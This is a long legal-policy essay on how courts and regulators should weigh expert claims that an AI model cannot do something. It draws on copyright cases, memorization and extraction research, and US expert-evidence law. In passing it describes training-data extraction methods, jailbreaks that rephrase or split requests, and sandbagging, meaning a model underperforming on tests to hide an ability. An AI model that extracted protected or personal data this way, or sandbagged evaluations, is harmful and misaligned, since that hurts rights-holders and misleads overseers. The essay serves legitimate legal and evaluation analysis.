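# How courts and regulators should weigh expert claims that an AI model cannot do something

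## When the law has to decide what an AI model cannot do

In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), found that Llama, a family of language models developed by Meta, "is not capable of generating enough text from the plaintiffs' books to matter." The court had accepted an inability claim, meaning a statement by an expert or a company that an AI model or product cannot produce a given result. Courts and regulators now meet such claims in several areas of law:

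- Copyright: a developer states that its model cannot reproduce a protected work.
- Data protection: a developer states that nobody can get personal data out of the model.
- Product liability: a manufacturer denies that its chatbot could have given the answer that allegedly led to an injury.
- Consumer protection: a company advertises a product as unable to do something, and an authority asks whether the advertisement misleads.
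- Child safety: the operator of an image generator states that users cannot make sexual images of children with it.
- Frontier-model safety rules: the developer of a highly capable model states that it cannot give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

Copyright alone accounts for more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Mark Lemley is a Stanford law professor who represented Meta earlier in *Kadrey*, and A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale.

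The finding about Llama is hard to prove because it is a claim about what a model cannot do. A single run can show that a model is able to reproduce a page of a novel, but showing that it cannot means ruling out every possible prompt, under every setting and on every repetition, and an expert can test only a small fraction of these. The court's wording is milder than a flat "cannot", since "enough to matter" leaves room for snippets, and elsewhere in the order the judge limited the point to what Llama can "currently" do. The finding still goes beyond what any expert observed, which was a finite set of outputs. The strength of a finite set of failures as evidence depends on how the model generates text.

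### How a language model produces text

A language model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, a program removes a word from a piece of text, has the model predict it, adjusts the weights in light of the error, and repeats this billions or trillions of times. Afterwards the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. An expert cannot search them like a folder of documents. Lemley and Cooper point out that even the people who build models usually cannot say what information a model has kept, or where. The evidence in these disputes therefore consists largely of attempts to make a model produce something.

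The model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words. Given the text so far, the model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. After "The dog barked at the", for example, it may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A separate rule, called the decoding procedure, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text.

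Many decoding procedures use sampling, which draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The same prompt can therefore give different answers. After "Harry", one run continues with "Potter" and another with "Truman", though the model has not changed. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle it returns the same answer to the same prompt every time, although differences in hardware or numerical precision can occasionally change the choice.

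The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the notation of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, slightly simplified, a passage of $\ell$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ following a prompt $p$ has the probability

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Small differences in the probability of each token compound into enormous differences in the probability of a whole paragraph. Suppose a novel contains a fifty-token passage and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99. It will then produce the passage in about 60 runs out of 100. At 0.9 per token, it will do so in about one run in 194, and at 0.5, about one in a quadrillion. An expert and an opponent could therefore test the same model at 0.9 per token and honestly report different results. The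 expert will almost certainly record a failure if she tries once, while the opponent should see about five successes in a thousand tries.

Under plain sampling, almost no passage has a probability of exactly zero, so a claim that a model "cannot" produce a passage is nearly always false in the strictest sense. It is more useful to ask how likely the passage is. Other settings produce true zeros. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens at each step, and greedy decoding gives every continuation but one a probability of zero. Those zeros apply only to the prompt and setting that produced them. Lemley and Cooper report that studies using greedy decoding missed a large amount of reproduced text that repeated sampling later revealed.

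### What later training and filters change

After this first stage, called pre-training, the model mostly just continues text. Developers then adjust the same weights in post-training to make the model useful and acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the main techniques. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others, often based on human reviewers' ratings.

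Refusal training, which belongs to this stage, teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as one for instructions to commit a crime. It makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after prompts that resemble those used in the training, but it does not necessarily remove the underlying knowledge or skill. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, notes that models trained to behave as chatbots tend not to emit their training data under the standard tests, but that researchers have still obtained such data from them by other means, including further fine-tuning. A refusal is good evidence of how the model responds to that kind of prompt, but weak evidence of what its weights contain.

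An output filter is software separate from the model that checks the text the model has generated and blocks some of it before the user sees it. An input filter does the same to the user's prompt before the model receives it. Engineers therefore distinguish the model from the deployed system, which is the model together with its instructions, filters, monitoring and access rules. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. A filter can keep a passage from every user of the system without changing the model's weights.

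The distinction matters more for open-weight models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download. A person who runs the weights on a private computer chooses the decoding procedure and runs the model without the developer's filters. A claim that relies on a filter therefore applies only to the developer's own product.

### Memorization, extraction, elicitation and jailbreaks

A model has memorized a piece of training data when its weights store that data in some form. The model then assigns an unusually high probability to that particular sequence. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95 per cent of the time. Extraction means getting the model to output memorized data verbatim or nearly so. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an article for lawyers, distinguishes extraction from regurgitation, in which the output contains training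 data that the user was not trying to obtain.

A valid extraction shows memorization, since a model cannot reproduce a long and distinctive passage by luck, but a failed extraction does not show that the passage is absent. Cooper and colleagues build this asymmetry into their definition of an extraction test, which has five parts: the model, the decoding procedure, a rule for choosing prompts, a score, and a rule for reading the score. Under the last rule, the result is either "memorized" or no claim. They design the test to limit false positives, which wrongly report memorization, and state that it does so "without saying anything about false negatives", the memorized passages it misses.

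Their measurements also support the other side of the argument. For Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger Llama models, a fifty-token passage from a book could count as memorized even if the model's probability of generating it was as low as $10^{-27}$, because comparable text from outside the training data was even less probable. Nobody could repeat a prompt often enough to see such a passage. A developer could therefore be right that users will never obtain it, even if the developer is wrong to claim that the model does not contain it. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for passages that will almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts.

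Scholars disagree about how much of this the law needs. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that proof of memorization, a technical property, is not proof of copying, a legal concept, and that recent writing confuses the two. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, a result they call unsatisfying as policy. If they are right, the effort needed to extract a work will be legally relevant, and experts will have to measure it.

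Elicitation, the wider term, covers any deliberate effort to get a model to show the most it can do, whether through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Extraction is elicitation aimed at training data. Elicitation can also target a skill, as when a laboratory tests whether a model can plan a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Some jailbreaks take little skill. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and that attacks succeed less often than they used to but still at a relatively high rate.

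### What a court does with the claim

A judge who has to rule on a claim that an AI model cannot do something will seldom run the tests and relies instead on expert witnesses, whose specialised knowledge entitles them to give opinions as well as report what they saw. The US federal rules separate the admissibility of their testimony from its weight. Admissibility is whether the court may hear the evidence at all. Weight is how persuasive the evidence is once heard, and the parties contest it through cross-examination and opposing witnesses.

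The judge decides whether expert testimony is admissible. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for federal judges, explains that the party offering a challenged expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The judge's duty to check this goes back to the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision. A 2023 amendment makes clear that the judge should also check that the expert does not overstate what the method can support. This is a real risk when tests show only that a model did not do something and the expert says that it cannot. If nobody objects, however, the judge need not make any of these findings, and the expert's claim can enter the case unexamined. Judges are also not supposed to choose between two reliable but conflicting opinions at this stage, so a court may properly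 hear one expert say that a model can do something and another say that it cannot.

The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how sure the court must be. In American civil cases the standard is usually "more likely than not", and in criminal cases it is "beyond reasonable doubt". When a claim is negative, the burden can decide the outcome. Suppose both sides test a model and neither gets much of the authors' text out of it. If the authors must prove that the model reproduces their books, they lose, and the company never has to prove inability. If the company must prove that the model does not reproduce them, the same limited tests may not be enough. *Kadrey* was decided on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. The party that invokes fair use bears the burden of proving the defence as a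 whole, but not each factor the court considers.

A court also decides on the evidence the parties bring. "Courts can't decide cases based on general understandings," the District Court wrote. Its finding about Llama came at summary judgment, which allows a judge to rule without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. The finding describes what these litigants showed about certain versions of a model by a certain date. Another court, with different parties and better tests, could reach the opposite conclusion about the same weights without either judge making a legal error.

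A regulator who writes or applies safety rules usually has a different task, which is to judge what may happen once millions of people have the product, some of whom will try harder than any tester did. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while officials who wait for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. Developers have faced a similar dilemma. In 2025 several of them released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A civil court that required a claimant to prove that capability would have found it unproven on the same evidence.

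Rules for the most capable models tend to impose continuing duties. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act covers evaluation, risk mitigation and the reporting of serious incidents, and California's SB 53 requires developers to be transparent about their safety frameworks. A regulator can reconsider whether a model is incapable of something when a new test appears, whereas a court's final judgment is difficult to reopen. The roles of courts and regulators overlap, because a court considering an injunction has to predict what a model will do, and a regulator imposing a fine normally has to establish what a model did.

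## What "cannot" can mean, and which meaning a legal question needs

An expert who tells a court that a model cannot do X, where X might be printing a chapter of a novel or revealing a patient's address, may mean any of five things:

- Absence: the weights do not hold what X needs.
- Infeasibility: no feasible effort gets X out of the model.
- Ordinary use: ordinary users do not get X.
- Blocking: the deployed system stops X before it reaches the user.
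- Track record: nobody has yet got X.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A model trained in 2024 contains nothing from a novel written in 2026, so a claim of absence is true. But the model can print the text if someone connects it to a web search, or pastes the novel into the prompt and asks for a copy, so a claim of infeasibility is false.

If an output is rare enough, testers may be unable to produce it with any feasible effort even though it occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fatal drug dose in one conversation out of 100 million, and no known prompt makes the error more likely. A laboratory that can run at most a million test conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A service that handles a billion such conversations a week will make the error about ten times a week, even though the laboratory can truthfully report that no effort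 within its means produced it.

A claim about ordinary use can be true even if the product blocks nothing. The product might print a chapter for anyone who types the opening lines, but its users only want help with their emails. A claim that the product blocks the chapter can also be true even if someone has already obtained it. For example, a journalist might obtain and publish the chapter on Monday, and the company might install a working filter on Tuesday.

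Finally, a model's weights can hold a text that no one has yet extracted, as was true of every extracted text before its first extraction. Lemley and Cooper think future methods will probably extract more than today's can.

### Inability relative to methods and budget

Most of these meanings fit one formula. Let $M$ be the model or deployed system, $T$ a task with a rule for what counts as success, $A$ the set of permitted methods, $B$ a budget of attempts, money or computing time, and $\tau$ a success threshold. For each method $a$, let $s_M(T, a, B)$ be the probability that someone who uses $a$ on $M$ within the budget succeeds at least once. Then $M$ is unable to do $T$, relative to $A$, $B$ and $\tau$, if

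$$\max_{a \in A} \; s_M(T, a, B) < \tau.$$

The claim is that even the best permitted method stays below the threshold. One method above the threshold refutes it, but testing ten methods that fall below does not prove it, because an untested method might do better. Permitting more methods or a larger budget can raise the best result but cannot lower it, so the claim is stronger when more is permitted. An expert who says "cannot" without naming the methods and the budget has therefore not said how strong the claim is.

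Suppose a model generates a particular passage in one run out of 1,000, and we say it "can" produce the passage if it has a 50 per cent or greater chance of doing so at least once in the runs allowed. That chance is about 10 per cent with 100 runs, so the model "cannot" produce the passage, but 63 per cent with 1,000 runs, so it can. The answer changes at 693 runs, although the model is the same.

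The choice of methods can matter even more. Beam search is a decoding procedure that follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Lemley and Cooper report that a single run will often return a passage with a one-in-a-thousand probability, because every other continuation is even less probable. An expert who allows only random sampling and an opponent who allows beam search can therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if each allows just one run.

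The formula covers three of the five meanings. For infeasibility, $A$ contains everything a determined and well-equipped person could do. For ordinary use, $A$ contains the prompts users actually write, and $B$ is their total use over, say, a year. For blocking, $M$ is the deployed system. Absence does not fit because it concerns what the weights contain, not whether any method succeeds, though it may explain why every method fails. A track record does not fit either, because it covers only the methods people happen to have tried.

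### A text that appears only when half of it is in the prompt

Suppose a model prints the last twenty lines of a forty-line poem only when the prompt contains the first twenty. It is unclear whether this model can reproduce the poem.

Lemley and Cooper argue that what matters is how much information a person has to put in to get a particular output. Their extreme example is Microsoft Word, which can produce the whole of *Hamlet*, but only if a user types it in, and nobody would say that Word contains the play. A file system is at the other extreme, since a user can retrieve a file's contents with just its name.

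By that measure, only the last twenty lines of the poem count, and only if a reader could not have guessed them from the first twenty, which any program that repeats its input could print. An expert can check this with a negative control, a case known to lack the capability. Here that would be a comparable poem from outside the training data. If the model continues the training poem word for word but never does so with the control, the weights contain the training poem's second half, and a claim that it is absent is false.

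*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* disputes this step. It compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the recognisable image emerges only during later processing. If the analogy holds, the output depends so heavily on the prompt and the tester's prior knowledge that it reveals little about the weights. Lemley and Cooper reply that a brain scan needs a second system to produce the picture, whereas in extraction the model under test generates the text itself. The reply seems right for the poem if the expert has run the control, but otherwise the objection stands.

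A prompt that supplies the first half of the poem should count as a permitted method if the dispute is about what the weights contain, but not if it is about readers who use the model to avoid buying the book, because someone who does not own the poem cannot supply its first half.

"Half" can also mean half of the whole work or half of each short passage. A model that needs fifty tokens to produce the next fifty may reproduce an entire book from its first paragraph, because the user can feed each output back in as the next prompt. Needing a prompt from the book may then be a small obstacle. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment in which a snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* led Llama 3.1 70B to generate a near-exact copy of the 304-page novel.

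### Different legal questions

The legal question should determine which model or system, methods, budget and threshold "cannot" refers to, and these vary from one legal question to another. A person injured by a chatbot's answer has to show, among other things, that the deployed product gave that answer on that occasion, so evidence that it almost never does so is only indirectly relevant. European data protection law treats a model as anonymous only if nobody is likely to extract personal data from it using means reasonably likely to be used, so "cannot" here means something close to "infeasible".

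Copyright law raises several of these questions at once. If the complaint is about outputs, the text that reaches users matters, so a filter may be a good answer, as in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about books, where filtering software stood between the model and the public. *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave an opinion in November 2026 in the court's first case on generative AI. An Advocate General's opinion advises the judges but does not bind them. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that Szpunar suggested Google could be liable for infringing responses from its chatbot Gemini.

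If the complaint is that the model itself is an unlawful copy, the weights matter even if no user ever sees the work. Two courts decided such cases within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite results.

### GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty Images v. Stability AI

GEMA, a German society that manages the rights of composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled in its favour. The court found that two versions of ChatGPT's model, 4 and 4o, contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and it ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

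The Munich judges inferred from the chatbot's answers that the model's weights contained the lyrics. They compared those answers with the lyrics in the training data. PwC's *LG München* explains that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The headnotes to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), add that a court may base such a finding on the output of a simple prompt. They also explain that memorization legally counts as reproduction because the model holds the work in a physical form and people can make the work perceptible indirectly.

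German copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied it to preparing the training material but not to training the model. If storing lyrics in the model is itself unlawful, a filter that kept them out of every answer would not cure the breach. OpenAI would have needed to show that the model did not contain the lyrics, and the model's answers to simple prompts had already refuted that. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court stretched "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope by applying it to memorization that is incidental to training.

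A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty accused Stability of secondary infringement, in this case importing and distributing an "infringing copy" in the United Kingdom. Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim, writing that the weights change as training exposes the model to copyright works, but that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

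As findings of fact, the two rulings conflict less than Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* suggests when it describes a sharp contrast between them. Burges Salmon, a British law firm, points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures. Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if done in the UK, and that this was enough to make the model an infringing copy. The judge's statement about storage therefore did not come from weighing rival extraction tests against each other.

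Lemley and Cooper add that the two courts considered different models, media and evidence. They also cite research that extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. Those extractions are a good reason not to treat the London ruling as proof that the model has memorized nothing, though they do not show that the weights hold Getty's photographs. The judge also found limited trade mark infringement because Getty's watermarks appeared in some generated pictures.

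Both losing parties appealed on the copyright question. The German case was still before the Higher Regional Court in Munich on 31 July 2026, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026), which reported that GEMA had also won most of a case against the music generator Suno. In the English case, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that no UK court had considered the question before and that the answer could affect software in general. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and the court had not ruled by the time of that account.

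The English appeal could change which expert evidence matters. Its central question is whether a model must store a copy of a work to be an "infringing copy". If Getty wins, a developer could prove that its model stores no copy and still lose, because liability would depend on how the developer made the weights and how users access the model. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that users in the UK import the weights only with the downloadable version, while the web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably escape liability.

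### Ease of extraction as a legal test

No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to adopt a test of whether a work can be extracted from the model "with relatively little effort". That test starts from the US Copyright Act, which requires a copy to be stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work from it.

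The Harry Potter novel passes this test for Llama 3.1 70B, but *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, for whom the case against Meta is named, does not. Meta had trained Llama on the book, yet the researchers' procedure produced only new prose, however long the prompt was. The output included names of characters that the prompt had not mentioned, so the model had kept some information about the book, though apparently not its text. Lemley and Cooper conclude that, as far as current methods can show, the model contains no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense.

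The difficult cases lie in between, such as a book that a model outputs once in a thousand attempts. Lemley and Cooper give arguments for and against calling this a copy. The argument against is that if the model stores the one output that matches the book, it seems also to store the 999 that do not, and it would then have to store more texts than the universe has atoms. The argument for is that the matching output may have a probability of one in a thousand while each of the others has a probability of one in a hundred million, a difference that only the training explains. They tentatively conclude that there is no copy when extraction takes thousands of attempts.

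One objection is that the test makes the legal status of a fixed set of numbers depend on other people's research. A company could distribute its weights lawfully in March and learn in June, after someone publishes a better method, that the same file contains an infringing copy. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will vary with the state of the art. The phrase "relatively little effort" is also vague. The one-in-a-thousand book looks hard to extract by random sampling, but beam search may extract it in one run. An expert who applies the test should therefore report the effort required by the best available method, since the most convenient method may greatly overstate it.

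### Outputs under realistic conditions

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, emphasizes what the public receives. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), dated 29 October 2026 and addressed to the New York court hearing the combined copyright cases against OpenAI, supports neither side. It concerns fair use, particularly whether a use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Sag argues that this "is measured by outputs under realistic conditions". He relies on a line of cases, including the one on Google's scanning of books, in which courts accepted technical copying that did not communicate the author's expression to a new audience and did no significant harm to the market.

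If Sag is right, evidence about ordinary use is directly relevant to fair use, and an extraction that takes an expert thousands of attempts carries much less weight. Lemley and Cooper would also prefer a rule based on outputs, but they doubt that current American law defines a copy that way. The statute covers works that people can reproduce from an object as well as works that reach an audience, and courts have protected even unpublished letters. Sag's argument survives this objection because fair use can excuse a copy that exists, but the same lawsuit may need both kinds of evidence. Extraction tests bear on whether the model contains a copy, and evidence of real use bears on whether the law excuses it.

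A more practical objection is that somebody has to decide which conditions are realistic. Lemley and Cooper cite experiments in which researchers needed jailbreaks to extract copyrighted books from ChatGPT 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. Prompting without a jailbreak is closer to ordinary use, but few users ask a chatbot to continue a novel page after page. Conditions also change when a company alters its filters or releases a model's weights, so a finding about realistic use should specify the product and date.

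Blocking might also matter because American courts disregard trivial (*de minimis*) copying. Lemley and Cooper suggest that courts could treat a copy as trivial if strong safeguards make it practically inaccessible, though they acknowledge that this would extend the existing doctrine.

### From failed tests to "cannot"

Suppose an expert made 10,000 attempts to get X from a model and recorded no success. The conclusion that the model cannot do X, in the sense that the case requires, follows only with the help of six premises, and each of them can fail:

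1. The test matches the legal question. The expert may have tested the hosted product in a dispute about the weights.
2. The expert sampled enough. An output that is too rare to appear in 10,000 runs may still appear in public use.
3. The expert tried hard enough. Another prompt, tool or decoding procedure may succeed.
4. Nothing merely hid the ability. The failures may come from refusal training, from a filter or from sandbagging, which is underperformance on a test by a model that could do better.
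5. The expert scored the outputs correctly. A rule that demands identical wording will record a failure when the model prints a whole page with one comma changed.
6. The result still holds. The developer may have updated the model since the test, or researchers may have found a better method.

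## What the law of expert evidence asks of a negative claim

An American federal judge can question each of those six premises before a jury hears the expert. This power comes from Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in three cases between 1993 and 1999. The experts in those cases claimed that a drug, a chemical or a defect had caused some harm, but the Court's reasoning also applies to claims that something is impossible.

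Before 1993 most courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court kept out a lie-detector test because scientists did not generally accept the technique. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, families claimed that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of epidemiological data, and the trial judge excluded this evidence under *Frye*. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that general acceptance is only one consideration, and that judges must decide whether a method is reliable. It listed five factors judges may consider: testing, peer review, the error rate, standards and controls, and general acceptance. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

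The families lost again when the case returned to the appeals court. According to the fourth edition of the National Academies' reference manual, published with the Federal Judicial Center, they lost because their experts had done the research for the lawsuit, had not published it and had not explained their methods. The court had "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability".

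In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the plaintiff blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts cited a study in which infant mice exposed to PCBs developed a different cancer. They also cited four studies of people, of which two found no statistically significant link, one did not mention PCBs, and one involved people exposed to other carcinogens as well. The Court found an "analytical gap" between these studies and the experts' conclusion, and held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. An expert who concludes from 10,000 failed prompts that a model cannot do something must similarly explain why the failures support that conclusion.

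Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in part, thought the majority was wrong to assess the studies one at a time when the experts had relied on all of them together. His point could help a developer, because failed prompts, a search of the training data and a measurement of the model's probabilities may together support a conclusion that none of them supports alone.

*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience. The expert in that case reasoned by elimination. He used four criteria of his own to look for signs of other causes, such as underinflation, and concluded that a defect had made the tyre fail, although some of the criteria pointed to underinflation. Many experts who claim that a model cannot produce a book also reason by elimination. They list the ways it might do so, try them, and conclude that no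 way is left. That conclusion is unreliable if the list is incomplete.

The Court also required experts to show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in their ordinary work. It observed that nobody had suggested the tyre expert would have reported a similar conclusion to his former employer, Michelin, on the same grounds. A judge could ask an AI expert whether she would tell a developer's safety team that a model cannot do something, based on the same tests.

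### Rule 702 after 2000 and 2023

An amendment in 2000 wrote the three decisions into Rule 702 by requiring sufficient facts, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods. Many judges still left it to the jury to decide whether the facts were sufficient and the methods reliably applied. The 2023 amendment therefore states in the rule that the party offering the opinion (the proponent) must show the court that each requirement is "more likely than not" met. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) records a unanimous proposal to write the same standard into the general rule on admissibility.

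The standard applies to the reliability of the opinion, not to its truth. At this stage, a developer that offers an inability claim has to show the judge that its expert probably used a sound method to find out whether the model can reproduce the book. A guess would not meet that standard, even if it were right. The developer does not have to show that the model probably cannot reproduce the book, and an opinion based on a sound method may still be wrong.

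The 2023 amendment also targets overstatement, and the National Academies contrast two criminal cases on this point. In *United States v. Machado-Erazo*, an expert gave the precise location of a defendant's phone, although the technology could place it only within a general area. The appeals court held that the trial judge should not have allowed this testimony. In *United States v. Protho*, a fibre analyst acknowledged that her method could never show that a fibre came from one source and no other, and the court upheld her testimony. The statement "the model did not reproduce the book in our tests" resembles the analyst's testimony, while "the model cannot reproduce the book" resembles the phone expert's.

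### The five factors applied to "this model cannot reproduce this book"

Suppose a developer's expert gives a model 10,000 prompts taken from a novel, finds no matching passage longer than a sentence, and concludes that "this model cannot reproduce this book".

The National Academies use *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) to illustrate the *Daubert* analysis. Prosecutors wanted to link a man to a gun through a mixture of several people's DNA on its handle. STRmix, a program that analyses such mixtures, gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1 in favour of his having contributed. The trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals court applied the factors and reversed.

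Researchers had tested STRmix on mixtures made in a laboratory, so they knew whose DNA each one contained. The claim about the novel is also testable, since a single successful extraction would refute it. But the judge needs to know whether the expert's procedure would have found the book if the model could reproduce it. The expert can check this with a positive control, a case where the model is known to have the capability. For Llama 3.1 70B, she could use the first Harry Potter novel, which the model reproduces almost whole. If her procedure fails to extract even that book, its failure with another novel means little. If it succeeds, she still has not shown that it would detect a book the model reproduces only with difficulty. A judge can demand more from the expert on testing than on any other factor, but the testing factor does not specify how many prompts are enough.

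Peer review counted in favor of STRmix, which more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had examined. It supports an inability claim less than the number of publications on extraction may suggest. Under Cooper and colleagues' definition, a failed extraction test supports no claim, so reviewers who approve such a test approve it only as a way to show that a model contains a text. An expert who cites that approval to show that a model does not contain a text is using the test for a purpose the reviewers did not assess. The lack of publications about this novel should count for little, because few journals would publish a failed attempt to extract one book. Courts do not require publication, and one appeals court has excused its absence for rare diseases, which are seldom studied.

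The error rate is the most informative factor if the expert reports the right one. STRmix correctly excluded people who had not contributed to a sample 99.1 per cent of the time, so the court knew how often STRmix wrongly implicated someone. An expert who claims that a model cannot reproduce a book should report the false-negative rate, which is how often her procedure finds nothing although the model can reproduce the book. She could test the procedure on twenty books that others have already extracted from the model by more expensive means. If it misses eight, the rate is 40 per cent. Forensic scientists measure examiners' errors in a similar way, using samples whose origin they know. Unlike them, however, the AI expert can test only on books that somebody has managed to extract, and her procedure may miss a larger share of the books that are harder to extract. In that case, the measured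 rate is too low by an unknown amount.

An association of forensic laboratories had issued standards for programs such as STRmix. The expert with the novel has more freedom because she can choose the passages, the length of the prompts, the decoding procedure and how close a match must be. The tyre expert in *Kumho* had similar freedom and lost partly for that reason. The expert with the novel can limit the problem by making these choices before she sees any results and by recording every prompt, setting and model version.

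*Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, shows why records matter. A 2026 memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, describes a damages expert in the case who had checked his figures with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot but could not recall his prompt. The court itself repeated a single prompt in Copilot and got a different value each time. It found no evidence that the tool was reliable.

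Whether a method is generally accepted depends on how lawyers describe it. Almost every specialist accepts that prompting a model and comparing its output with a book can show that the model can reproduce the book, but far fewer would accept that a given number of failures shows that it cannot. A lawyer defending the expert's opinion will use the first description and an opponent the second, so applying this factor mostly repeats the dispute. The factor is more useful against an expert who relies on a procedure that the field has abandoned, such as a single run with greedy decoding.

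The list of five factors is open-ended. Courts also consider whether an expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations, which may matter more for an inability claim than any of the five. An expert who has not ruled out refusals, filters and scoring errors has not shown that the failures in her tests reflect the model's ability.

### Excluding the opinion, narrowing it, or finding it insufficient

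A judge who doubts the expert's "cannot" has three options.

The first option is to exclude the opinion. This is right if the expert tested the hosted chatbot when the dispute is about the model's weights, cannot say what prompts she used, or ignores contrary research. In a case about a diabetes drug, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert whose 2019 report did not account for studies published since 2015, all of which contradicted him. An expert who claims that a model cannot reproduce a book, but disregards published research that extracted the book from that model, should expect similar treatment.

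The judge can instead admit a narrower opinion. In *United States v. Hill*, another case about phone location, the appeals court accepted an agent's testimony that phone records were "consistent" with the defendant's presence near certain places, because he made clear that they could not establish an exact address. The AI expert might similarly say, "In 10,000 attempts with prompts of fifty tokens, under the settings listed, this version of the model produced no matching passage longer than a sentence." The judge would then stop her from adding that the model cannot produce a longer one.

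The third option is to admit the opinion and find that it does not prove the point. Once the proponent has shown a sufficient basis for the opinion, any remaining gaps affect its weight, not its admissibility. The committee's note to the 2023 amendment gives the example of an expert who has not read every existing study. Similarly, a judge should not exclude the opinion merely on a suspicion that a cleverer prompt would work. In *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch*, a judge had excluded a fire investigator's conclusion as speculative and contradicted by eyewitnesses. An appeals court reversed because the factfinder should weigh such matters. But *Daubert* also allows a court to rule against a party whose admitted evidence is too weak for a reasonable jury to accept.

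When the tests are sound and only the word "cannot" goes too far, the narrower opinion seems the best choice. It keeps useful data in the case and removes the claim they do not support. But a jury may still take the narrower opinion to mean "cannot". In *Protho*, a concurring judge would have excluded the fibre analyst's evidence. The judge credited her for never claiming a match, but thought she had implied one by repeatedly insisting that two random fibres would not be expected to share so many features. An AI expert who repeats "10,000 attempts" may likewise imply "cannot", so the trial judge should also let the jury hear what the expert did not try.

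Rulings on whether to admit an expert are hard to predict because, under *Joiner*, appeals courts review them only for abuse of discretion. Two trial judges could rule differently on the same report, and both rulings could survive appeal.

### Unproven ability is not proven inability

The families in *Daubert* lost because they had no admissible evidence that Bendectin caused birth defects, and no court had to find that the drug was safe. Similarly, if authors fail to prove in court that a model can reproduce their books, they lose their case, but the judgment does not establish that the model cannot reproduce them.

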